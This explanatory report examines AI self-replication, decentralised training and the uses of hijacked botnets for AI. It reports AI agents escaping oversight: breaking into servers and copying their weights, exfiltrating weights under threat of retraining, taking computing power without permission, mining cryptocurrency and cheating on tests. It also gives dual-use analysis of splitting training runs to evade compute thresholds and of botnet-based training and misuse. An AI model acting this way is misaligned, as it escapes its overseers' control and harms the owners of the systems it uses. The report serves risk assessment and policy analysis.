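The Claude models were better at breaking into servers than at setting up a working copy of a model. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 attempts that it did not refuse, but only six ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4 almost entirely because it was better at moving the weights and getting the model to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks.

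The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Each stage started from a successful copy, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second stage and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. If the stages are independent, an unaided chain of three copies would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. But a copy could attack more than one server. At a 6% success rate, it would make one new copy for roughly every 17 servers it attacked, so the number of copies would grow if each lasted long enough to attack more than 17.

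In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread without human help from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. The demonstration shows that a full chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one succeeds.

The targets were much easier to attack than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The prompt also gave the agent the server's address. Real targets would also need suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding servers with both GPUs and a usable flaw is probably the main obstacle. The scans of exposed Ollama servers described earlier don't show how many such servers exist.

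The Hugging Face incident suggests that the hacking part of this obstacle offers less protection than it seemed to. Two months after Palisade published its results, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems using previously unknown flaws. However, the agents did not copy their own weights, and OpenAI did not test whether they could. OpenAI announced tighter control over access to its weights in a summary post about the incident.

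AI companies have given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, but Air and colleagues note that the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that cannot delay a model's release.

### Resource-seeking or a side effect of training

An agent can complete almost any long task more easily if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off. Theorists have therefore expected since at least 2008 that capable agents would seek resources and protect themselves, whatever their final goal. On this view, ROME's mining and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents are early examples of this behaviour.

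Some laboratory results support this. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and were under operational pressure. They also cite Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. But researchers set up these situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in normal use.

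The other reading is that training rewarded the agents for getting results by any means, and their environment gave them too many ways to do so. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In an earlier training task, an agent earned a reward for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that models often take "the path of least resistance" despite their instructions.

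When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour, although even a low rate per task could produce incidents across millions of tasks.

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told Insurance Journal (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026) that the models also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, which suggests a deeper problem. A model that habitually takes shortcuts could also take computing power without permission if that were the easiest way to get a high score. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one reason a model might start unauthorised copies inside an AI company is that training rewards it for aggressively pursuing whatever looks like success.

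In OpenAI's incidents, the agents seem more likely to have taken computing power as a side effect of pursuing their tasks than for its own sake. They took machines while trying to get test answers, and were more likely to join the message board and the attacks when their tasks were harder. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake would probably have taken them during easy tasks too.

ROME's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because mining cryptocurrency did not help it complete its tasks. The mining is also weak evidence of resource-seeking without any sign that the agent planned to use the money. The training scores from those episodes would show whether the agent was rewarded for mining.

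## Training one model across scattered machines

Scattered machines can easily run separate jobs, but to train one model they have to keep synchronising their copies of its weights. Until a few years ago, that required connections far faster than those of the internet.

### Why training normally needs one site

In the usual method, data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After every batch, each group calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each step sends about as much data across the network as the model itself contains.

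Training a large model over ordinary internet connections is impractically slow if the machines must exchange full gradients at every update. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years.

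Large companies can use private cables to move data between sites fast enough for training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across 23 American sites that together draw 10 gigawatts and are linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 million gigabits a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the datacenters. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart.

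A developer who can't afford private cables, or doesn't want the attention they would draw, needs a training method that requires less communication between machines.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site train alone for many steps before it reports what it has learned. Google DeepMind researchers published the method in 2023, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set it out in formulas. With the compression that later versions add, it works like this:

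1. Every site receives the same copy of the model's weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H ordinary steps without contacting the others.
3. Site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get the change: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The site compresses Δₘ and sends it.
5. The system averages the changes from all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
6. Every site goes back to θ and applies the average change, so that all the copies are identical again.
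7. The sites start the next round from step 2.

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets a better model by treating Δ as a gradient and adding momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds.

The sites now communicate once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. But the copies diverge as they train on different data, and averaging them may not produce a good model, even if each copy is good. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers trained for up to 500 steps between communications with only a small loss in performance.

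Compression can save even more. SparseLoCo, the version used in the largest run so far, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. Sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. The site keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

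### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

Basic DiLoCo sends less data in total, but sends it all in one burst while the GPUs wait. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training during each transfer and apply the averaged fragment a few steps late, which makes little difference to the model if the delay is short. This lowers the peak speed the connection needs and avoids most of the waiting. However, all the sites must still stay synchronised, so one slow or broken site can delay the others.

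Decoupled DiLoCo removes this last dependence. Each site trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can go ahead as soon as one site has sent its fragments, though it normally waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can copy the current state from another site and rejoin.

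Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. They simulated the failures of a system with 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight sites, the machines spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can also drop broken chips. The models trained by the two systems scored about the same on tests of text and images. The largest model in the paper's scaling tests had 9 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

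Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over real network connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a speed that existing lines between datacenters can provide (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation reported in the same announcement, eight datacenters needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198.

Google wants to use spare and older chips wherever they are. Its team mixed two generations of TPUs in one run and added sites partway through, without making the model worse. The same flexibility would help anyone whose machines are mismatched or might disappear without notice, as hijacked ones do.

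### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters, was produced by the largest training run over the internet for which developers have published full figures. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and the team announced the finished model the following March. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens works out to 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about one-twentieth of the AI Act's threshold.

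*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone could join without permission to earn cryptocurrency from a blockchain network called Bittensor. Participants might send useless updates or copy someone else's work to collect the reward, so a program tests whether updates improve the model. A participant gets a negative score if their update helps more on random data than on the data they were supposed to use. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no single one can dominate the average.

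Taking part required far more than an ordinary computer. Cruz notes in *Orion-100B* that each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. At least 70 participants took part at some point. The system accepted updates from at most 20 per round and averaged 16.9, so about 135 of the best GPUs available were typically working on the model at once.

Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. The GPUs therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller run from 2024, the figure was about 82%.

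The connection speeds reported for Covenant-72B don't match its reported transfer time. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Even after 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to send at the upload limit, twice the reported time for the entire exchange. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes a second, which would make them eight times as high. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that training works over fast business connections, but weaker evidence for home broadband.

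The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of about the same size, scored 65.6% in the same comparison after training on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looked a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

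### Claims of larger runs

Several groups have since announced runs with more parameters. Parameter count doesn't measure how much training a model received, so this table gives both the parameter count and the amount of training. The last column is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 |
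| Consilience 40B (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6×10^20 |

Orion-100B used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. Its developers stopped training after two days because of the cost, and they describe the run as a test of whether the system works. The system removes a limit of DiLoCo, which needs room for the entire model at every site. Orion's developers instead used pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into 16 stages, each on a single A100 GPU. They ran three such chains at five American datacenters. The GPUs in a chain have to pass on their intermediate results, called activations, for every piece of text. A compression method cut these from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. With connections of roughly one gigabit per second, the system trained about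 65% as fast as GPUs in one place. The run was too short to show whether the compression would harm a finished model.

0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over one-gigabit-per-second connections in July 2025, before Covenant-72B began. Its announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the run is hard to compare with others. The company has started retraining the model in public. Another Bittensor developer demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* put that run at about 140 steps, which is very early in training.

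Covenant's team left Bittensor in April 2026, and its successors planned to train a trillion-parameter model (BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, 2026). By August, that part of the network had produced a 10-billion-parameter model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* explains that competitors took turns trying to improve on the best version, so it wasn't a joint run. In June, the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards (Fair Observer, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, 2026). That seems to be the closest anyone has come to using ordinary people's computers, but the model was a ninth the size of Covenant-72B, which still appears to hold the record for total computing.

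### Estimating what distance costs

Rahman's simulator, which produced the estimate of $31 million for 10^25 FLOP given earlier, starts from the total number of operations that the chips perform. It then multiplies that total by an efficiency factor, η, to find how much computing at a single site would have had the same effect:

Useful compute = nominal compute × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

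- η_H is the loss from synchronising rarely. The formula is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps cost about 9%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Based on Covenant-72B, Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned different things. It gets worse with more copies and better with larger models, and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90.
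- η_act is the loss from compressing activations. It applies only when a model is split across sites.

In the 10^25 example, each of the 34 sites has 16 GH200 chips and a 100-megabit connection. Running at 40% of their rated speed for about two years, the 544 chips perform about 2.75×10^25 operations. The 160-billion-parameter model fits at each site, so η_act is 1. With 19 local steps per round, η_H is about 0.94. The simulator gives a total η of 0.37, so η_rep is about 0.40. More than half of the computing is therefore lost because 34 copies learn separately, while the other two penalties have little effect. Multiplying 2.75×10^25 by 0.37 gives about 10^25.

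The chips cost $28,000 each, or $15.2 million in total. Rahman multiplies this by 1.64 to include the servers around them and by 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster, which gives $30.7 million. Electricity, premises and staff would cost extra. The same training at one site would need about a third of the hardware.

Connection speed changes the price dramatically at the low end:

| Connection | Cheapest arrangement | η | Hardware cost |
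|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 3,082 sites, in pairs that share a model | 0.42 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 megabits a second | 168 sites | 0.15 | $118.6 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 34 sites | 0.37 | $30.7 million |
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 sites | 0.82 | $12.9 million |

At a gigabit a second, the sites can synchronise after every two steps, so the copies have little time to diverge. At 10 megabits a second, the cheapest option is to use 90 times as many sites, grouped in pairs, with each site in a pair holding half of a larger model. A developer who can pay almost a million dollars for the hardware at one site can presumably also pay for a good internet connection, so the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones. Signal delay makes no real difference, because sending the data takes far longer.

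### How far the estimate can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main penalties to published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The 10^25 example has ten times the parameters and about twice the copies. That is a considerable extrapolation, but far smaller than in the simulator's most ambitious case, which reaches 10^26 FLOP with 2,353 copies and $3.8 billion of hardware. Epoch AI separately estimated a smaller loss from extra copies. It found that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, and extended that trend to a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. On that curve, 34 sites would need about twice as much computing as one, compared with 2.7 times as much in the simulator, so the cost could well be lower than $30.7 million on this count.

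Rahman treats Covenant-72B as confirmation, because it matched Llama 2 after training on fewer tokens. This is only partly convincing, because Covenant's developers had better training data than Meta had in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues themselves warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled. A proper test would train the same model twice on the same data, once at a single site and once across many. Nobody has published such a test at that size.

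Rahman's traffic estimate of less than 40 megabits a second for each site is another weak point. In Covenant's system, every participant downloads every other participant's update, so the downloads grow with the number of copies. With 34 copies of a 160-billion-parameter model and the same compression, each site would download about 144 gigabytes after every 19 steps, which would take over three hours at 100 megabits a second. The simulator therefore seems to model an exchange that transfers less data, perhaps through a server that averages the updates and sends back a single result. That result would be harder to compress, because each copy selects different weights. Gigabit connections mostly remove the problem, and the large runs that have worked so far had connections of about that speed or faster.

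Data could be harder to get than bandwidth. The 10^25 example uses about 29 trillion tokens by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The $3.8 billion case would need about 235 trillion. Rahman assumes the developer can find enough good text without repeating any, and acknowledges that this assumption is generous.

The run uses so much data because the model is too small for the amount of compute. A developer with 10^25 useful FLOP at one site would normally train a larger model on less text, but here the model has to fit into the memory of 16 chips. The simulator applies a further penalty for this imbalance, a factor of 0.625 in the 10^25 example, which gives the lower figure of 6.4×10^24 FLOP mentioned earlier. Rahman argues that the penalty is too harsh when the imbalance is modest, because companies often train small models for longer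 to make them cheaper to run.

The penalty is much greater at larger scales. The $3.8 billion case passes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but after the penalty it is worth only 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which is no more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Spending more than 100 times as much buys a little over three times the quality-adjusted computing. Rahman's conclusion that scattered hardware could match current frontier models is therefore hard to reconcile with the simulator's figures. The estimate is much better evidence that a developer could cross legal thresholds than that it could catch up with the leading companies.

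Rahman chose the two-year limit for a world in which a treaty has slowed AI progress. At today's pace, anyone who trains for more than about four and a half months would do better to wait and start later with newer chips and methods. Finishing the 10^25 run in four and a half months would take more than five times as many chips, costing at least $165 million, and the extra copies would raise the cost further.

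### How much computing could a network collect?

Epoch AI looked at a different kind of project, which pools the machines of many small companies and individuals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) recommends calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites and "decentralised" when a community contributes machines with nobody in charge. By these definitions, the developer in the simulator is doing distributed training. Covenant-72B is much closer to decentralised training, although a central program still chose the updates.

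Epoch AI sees collecting enough hardware as the main obstacle for decentralised projects. It found that the computing used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. At the end of 2025, frontier runs still used roughly 1,000 times as much computing. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

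To see whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 operations a second, enough for about 2×10^25 FLOP over 100 days of training. The Bitcoin network represents around $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

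The lower end of that range may be optimistic. Kryś and colleagues also mention Folding@home, with its 280,000 GPUs, but warn that its raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI because the calculations are so different. Growth in 2026 also looks slower than the trend. At 20-fold annual growth, someone should by now have trained a model with nearly ten times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but no published run has used close to that much.

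Reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve a model after the main training, suits scattered machines much better. The model's attempts at each task are separate pieces of inference, so distant machines can produce them with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back the text. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The attempts used about four times as much computing as the training itself.

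Neither paper predicts that the big companies will lose their lead. Kryś and colleagues argue that these companies can adopt any useful method from decentralised projects and will still have far more chips. The researchers worry more about a customer who splits one training run among several cloud providers, so that each provider sees only a job below the legal threshold. INTELLECT-1's machines contacted one another only once every 38 minutes, and a careful customer could make contact less frequent or irregular. A provider would be unlikely to notice unless the providers compared their records.

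## What a hijacked botnet could train or run

The largest training runs over the internet used powerful GPUs that their owners contributed willingly, whereas a botnet consists mostly of ordinary devices whose owners don't know they are taking part. Its value for AI depends on whether the operator wants to run a small model, produce practice attempts for reinforcement learning, or pretrain a large model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

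### An example with 100,000 gaming PCs

Suppose a botnet contains 100,000 home PCs, each with a mid-range gaming GPU. The GPU has 12 gigabytes of memory and a rated speed of 25 trillion operations a second, of which AI software uses 20%. The PCs are available a third of the time. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, the botnet performs:

100,000 × 25 trillion × 0.2 × ⅓ × 31.5 million ≈ 5×10^24 FLOP

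This is half the AI Act's threshold, before any losses from coordinating the machines. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would do the same work in about a day and a half. On average, the whole botnet is as fast as about 420 H100s, or 52 servers.

The botnet's memory is also split into 12-gigabyte pieces connected only by home internet, which severely limits some jobs but hardly affects others. The table assumes an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 gigabytes, for the first two jobs and a 70-billion-parameter model for pretraining.

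| Job | Memory | Connection | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a small model | 4 gigabytes on one PC, plus working space | Almost nothing after the first download | Long enough for one answer |
| Producing attempts for reinforcement learning | The same | Up to 4 gigabytes for each new version of the model | A few minutes per attempt |
| Pretraining a large model | All 12 gigabytes on each of 94 PCs | Constant traffic between PCs | Months, with replacements ready |

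### What real botnets consist of

Many botnets have more than 100,000 devices, but the largest contain few gaming PCs. In November 2026, Google and its partners broke up a network of 1.3 million Android TV boxes with preinstalled malware. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the operation probably also cut off 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines. *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an earlier operation that disrupted a network of more than two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) describes four more botnets of devices such as video recorders, webcams and routers.

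Criminals use these devices to disguise where their internet traffic comes from or to flood websites with requests. Both uses need an internet connection but very little computing power. A typical router or TV box doesn't have enough memory for even a 4-gigabyte model. It could still help an intruder reach a better machine, since one of the four botnets used hijacked TV boxes to access other devices on the same home network.

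Published botnet sizes can also be misleading because some count every device ever infected. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) covers SocksEscort, a network that infected 369,000 devices over 16 years but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026.

The closest match to the example is a pair of malware programs, Amadey and StealC, which criminals often use together. Microsoft linked them to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). But instead of a separate graphics card, most PCs use integrated graphics, which are built into the main processor and share the computer's ordinary memory.

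Reports on botnets rarely list the victims' GPUs, so sales forecasts have to serve as a rough guide. *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecast that 12% of PCs would have a separate GPU over the next five years. One quarter earlier, Jon Peddie Research had forecast 25%. *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (Peddie, 2026) counted 120 GPUs, integrated and separate, for every 100 PCs. If nearly every PC has integrated graphics, about 20% also have a separate GPU, which is between the two forecasts.

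If 12% to 25% of the 140,000 infected computers had a separate GPU, the botnet would have between 17,000 and 35,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were as good as the one in the example, they would match only 70 to 150 H100s.

Many hijacked PCs would be worse than those in the example, because graphics cards with a lot of memory are expensive. In a hardware survey by the game store Steam, 25.9% of PCs had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, but HotHardware suspects that many of these have integrated GPUs using ordinary memory. The most common card sold with 16 gigabytes was in only 2.4% of PCs, and some versions of that card have just 8. To collect 100,000 PCs like those in the example, an operator would therefore have to infect at least 400,000 typical PCs, and probably far more.

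### Volunteers compared with victims

Volunteer projects show how much computing power home machines can provide when their owners cooperate. At its peak, Folding@home had 4.8 million ordinary processors and 280,000 GPUs. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the GPUs did about 94% of the work, so each GPU contributed about as much as 270 processors. A botnet of PCs without good GPUs would therefore contribute very little computing power.

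Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8 trillion operations a second each, compared with 5 trillion for a running PC in the example. Even allowing for differences in the calculations involved, this suggests the example's speed is not wildly optimistic.

Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, propose training AI models on volunteers' idle phones and laptops. They note that smartphones are idle at least 75% of the time. In their test, 100 training steps on a very small model took 250 seconds on a workstation GPU, 480 on a laptop and 3,510 on a phone. The laptop and phone used less electricity in total than the GPU, but that saving does not matter to a botnet operator, whose victims pay for the electricity.

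Hijacking has several costs that volunteer projects largely avoid:

- **Machines drop out.** A volunteer can leave a computer on overnight. A hijacker has to accept the hours the owner happens to keep it on, and loses the machine when the owner removes the malware.
- **Owners may notice.** The workstation GPU in Xue and colleagues' test drew 220 watts. Running one for eight hours a day would add about 53 kilowatt-hours to a monthly electricity bill, along with heat and fan noise. ITPro's *Europol hails triple takedown with Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, and Elysium sting operations* reports that many victims of another group of botnets didn't know about the infection, but stealing passwords puts far less strain on a computer. A careful operator could use the GPU more gently, at the price of less output.
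- **Results may be false.** Researchers from Proofpoint and IBM built a program that imitated a computer infected with StealC, and the criminals' servers sent it further malware. Defenders could use a similar program to join an AI botnet and send it harmful training updates. An operator could test the updates, as Covenant-72B's developers did, but that takes computing power and might miss subtle tampering.
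- **Defenders seize the controllers.** In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers behind Amadey and StealC, and Microsoft cut off the criminals' control of more than 18,000 computers. Five months later, police took down another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

StealC's remaining servers suggest that a botnet can survive one police operation, and SocksEscort lasted 16 years. But an interruption harms a training run more than it harms a business that sells stolen passwords, because training needs the same machines to keep working together.

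### Running small models

A GPU has to read all of a model's weights from memory to produce the next token of a text. If the memory can deliver 360 gigabytes a second and the model takes up 4 gigabytes, the GPU can produce at most 90 tokens a second for one text. That takes only about 1.4 trillion operations a second, and the example GPU can do 5 trillion, so it could write several texts at once and produce more than 90 tokens a second in total.

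The PCs don't need to communicate with one another for this job. If one switches off, the operator loses an unfinished answer and can send the request elsewhere. At 90 tokens a second each, the 100,000 PCs would produce about 260 billion tokens a day, allowing for the hours when they are unavailable.

Harmful campaigns need very little of this computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much would be needed to repeat several real campaigns with AI models of up to 30 billion parameters. The disinformation estimate is based on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. Puri assumed up to 100,000 posts of up to 100 tokens each, or at most 10 million tokens. One PC from the example could generate these in about four days, running eight hours a day.

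The phishing case was a fraud that cost Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, more than $46 million in 2015. Puri's upper assumptions come to 12.5 million tokens, which would take the same PC five days. Puri also multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching the victims, but two PCs could still finish within a month.

Live voice fraud needs a fast machine more than it needs many machines, because the system has to understand the victim and answer within a second or two. Puri found that ten V100s, datacenter GPUs released in 2017, would have enough computing power for every campaign in the study. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

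These estimates cover how much computing the campaigns need, but not whether such small models would succeed, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. One experiment Puri cites found that a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. Small models are also improving quickly. Puri found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year, although some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

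Legal limits on computing power can't easily prevent such campaigns. By the usual formula, even a model with 30 billion parameters would need only 6×10^17 FLOP to write the 10 million tokens of disinformation. Puri estimates that one scientific project, which predicted the structures of 559 proteins, took between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop ordinary research.

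Criminals could also put a small model inside malware, so that the malware can make decisions without contacting its operator. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in an isolated laboratory with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model gained control of some deliberately vulnerable services but completed only 10.9% of its tasks, partly because it invented commands and misread results. The researchers ran it on their own computer instead of a victim's, so the test doesn't show whether a victim would notice it.

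Hijacked PCs can run small models, but a criminal who only wants to generate text doesn't need 100,000 PCs. A large botnet is probably more useful for sending the text from many home internet addresses, which makes it harder to block. Hijacked TV boxes can also do this, because it doesn't require running a model.

### Producing attempts for reinforcement learning

Hijacked PCs could also generate the attempts at tasks that reinforcement learning uses for training, and send them to a central trainer. Epoch AI notes that generating these attempts is limited mainly by memory speed, which makes gaming GPUs more useful here than their arithmetic speed suggests.

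The model has to fit on one PC. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model would take up 16 gigabytes, too much for the example GPU. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit easily.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes just under two minutes at 90 tokens a second, so a PC that switches off loses very little work. The results are also easy to send, because one PC's daily output of about 2.6 million tokens is only 12 megabytes of text.

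Sending out new versions of the model is much harder. One PC could download 4 gigabytes in just over five minutes at 100 megabits a second, but a server with a 10-gigabit connection would need nearly four days to send the 400 terabytes required for all 100,000. The PCs could pass pieces of the model to one another, as file-sharing networks do, though internet providers might notice that much traffic. The operator could also train a small add-on and send out only that. Some delay is acceptable because, according to Epoch AI, attempts often come from a version two to five updates old.

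Fake results are less of a problem than in pretraining if a computer can check the answers. The trainer can run submitted code or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and reject any attempt whose claimed score is wrong.

The operator would still need datacenter GPUs for the central trainer. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to train on them. At that ratio, the full botnet would need a trainer with about 100 H100s, and one server with eight H100s could keep up with roughly 7,700 PCs. A botnet could therefore make a small stolen or rented cluster several times more productive. This is the most plausible way for hijacked PCs to help train a model, but none of the botnet investigations described earlier found anyone doing it.

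### Pretraining a large model

Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. A common method uses 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages used to update it. The example GPU can therefore train a model of at most 0.75 billion parameters, and fewer once the text being processed takes up memory.

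If every PC trained its own copy of a model that small, the botnet would have enough computing power to process 1,100 trillion tokens in a year, about 75 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The operator would run out of useful text long before then, and the model would still be tiny.

A larger model has to be divided among several PCs. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory, spread across 94 PCs. They would form a chain like Orion-100B's, each passing its results to the next. For a model of this size, each PC would commonly pass on 8,192 numbers per token, and training would require sending a similar amount back. At 2 bytes per number, a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could handle about 230 tokens a second. Each GPU could process its part of the model about five times as fast, so it would be idle most of the time.

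Compression can largely solve this problem. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis cut such traffic by a factor of up to 100. Dropouts are harder to handle. If every PC stays on for one eight-hour stretch a day, a chain of 94 will lose a machine about every five minutes. A replacement would have to copy about 9 gigabytes of weights and running averages from another machine, which takes 20 minutes at 60 megabits a second. To keep the chain running, the operator would need at least one backup for every PC in it.

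About 33,000 of the 100,000 PCs would be on at any time, enough for about 175 chains with a backup for every machine. The backups would roughly halve the useful output. Averaging 175 separately trained copies of the model would reduce what remained by nearly two-thirds, if Epoch AI's estimate for DiLoCo holds at this scale. That would leave about 10^24 FLOP a year, twice what Covenant-72B used, and the botnet would take ten years to reach the AI Act's threshold.

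This assumes that the operator never loses control and receives no harmful updates. The computers infected with Amadey and StealC, which have 17,000 to 35,000 GPUs, would probably deliver less computation in a year than Covenant-72B's training used. The operator would get a model well behind those anyone can download for free. Pretraining a competitive large model on hijacked home PCs is therefore very unlikely.

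Changing an existing model is much easier, because fine-tuning doesn't have to update every weight. Willison (2024) describes a method that compresses a 70-billion-parameter model to about 35 gigabytes, so a desktop PC with two 24-gigabyte gaming GPUs can fine-tune it. An intruder with one unusually good gaming PC could use such a method to weaken a downloaded model's refusals without building a botnet.

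### A few servers instead of thousands of PCs

A hijacked server with eight H100s is as fast as about 1,900 of the example PCs, given that each PC is available only a third of the time. Its 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, linked by fast connections, is enough to train every weight in a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Two such servers could hold the 70-billion-parameter model that would need 94 of the PCs.

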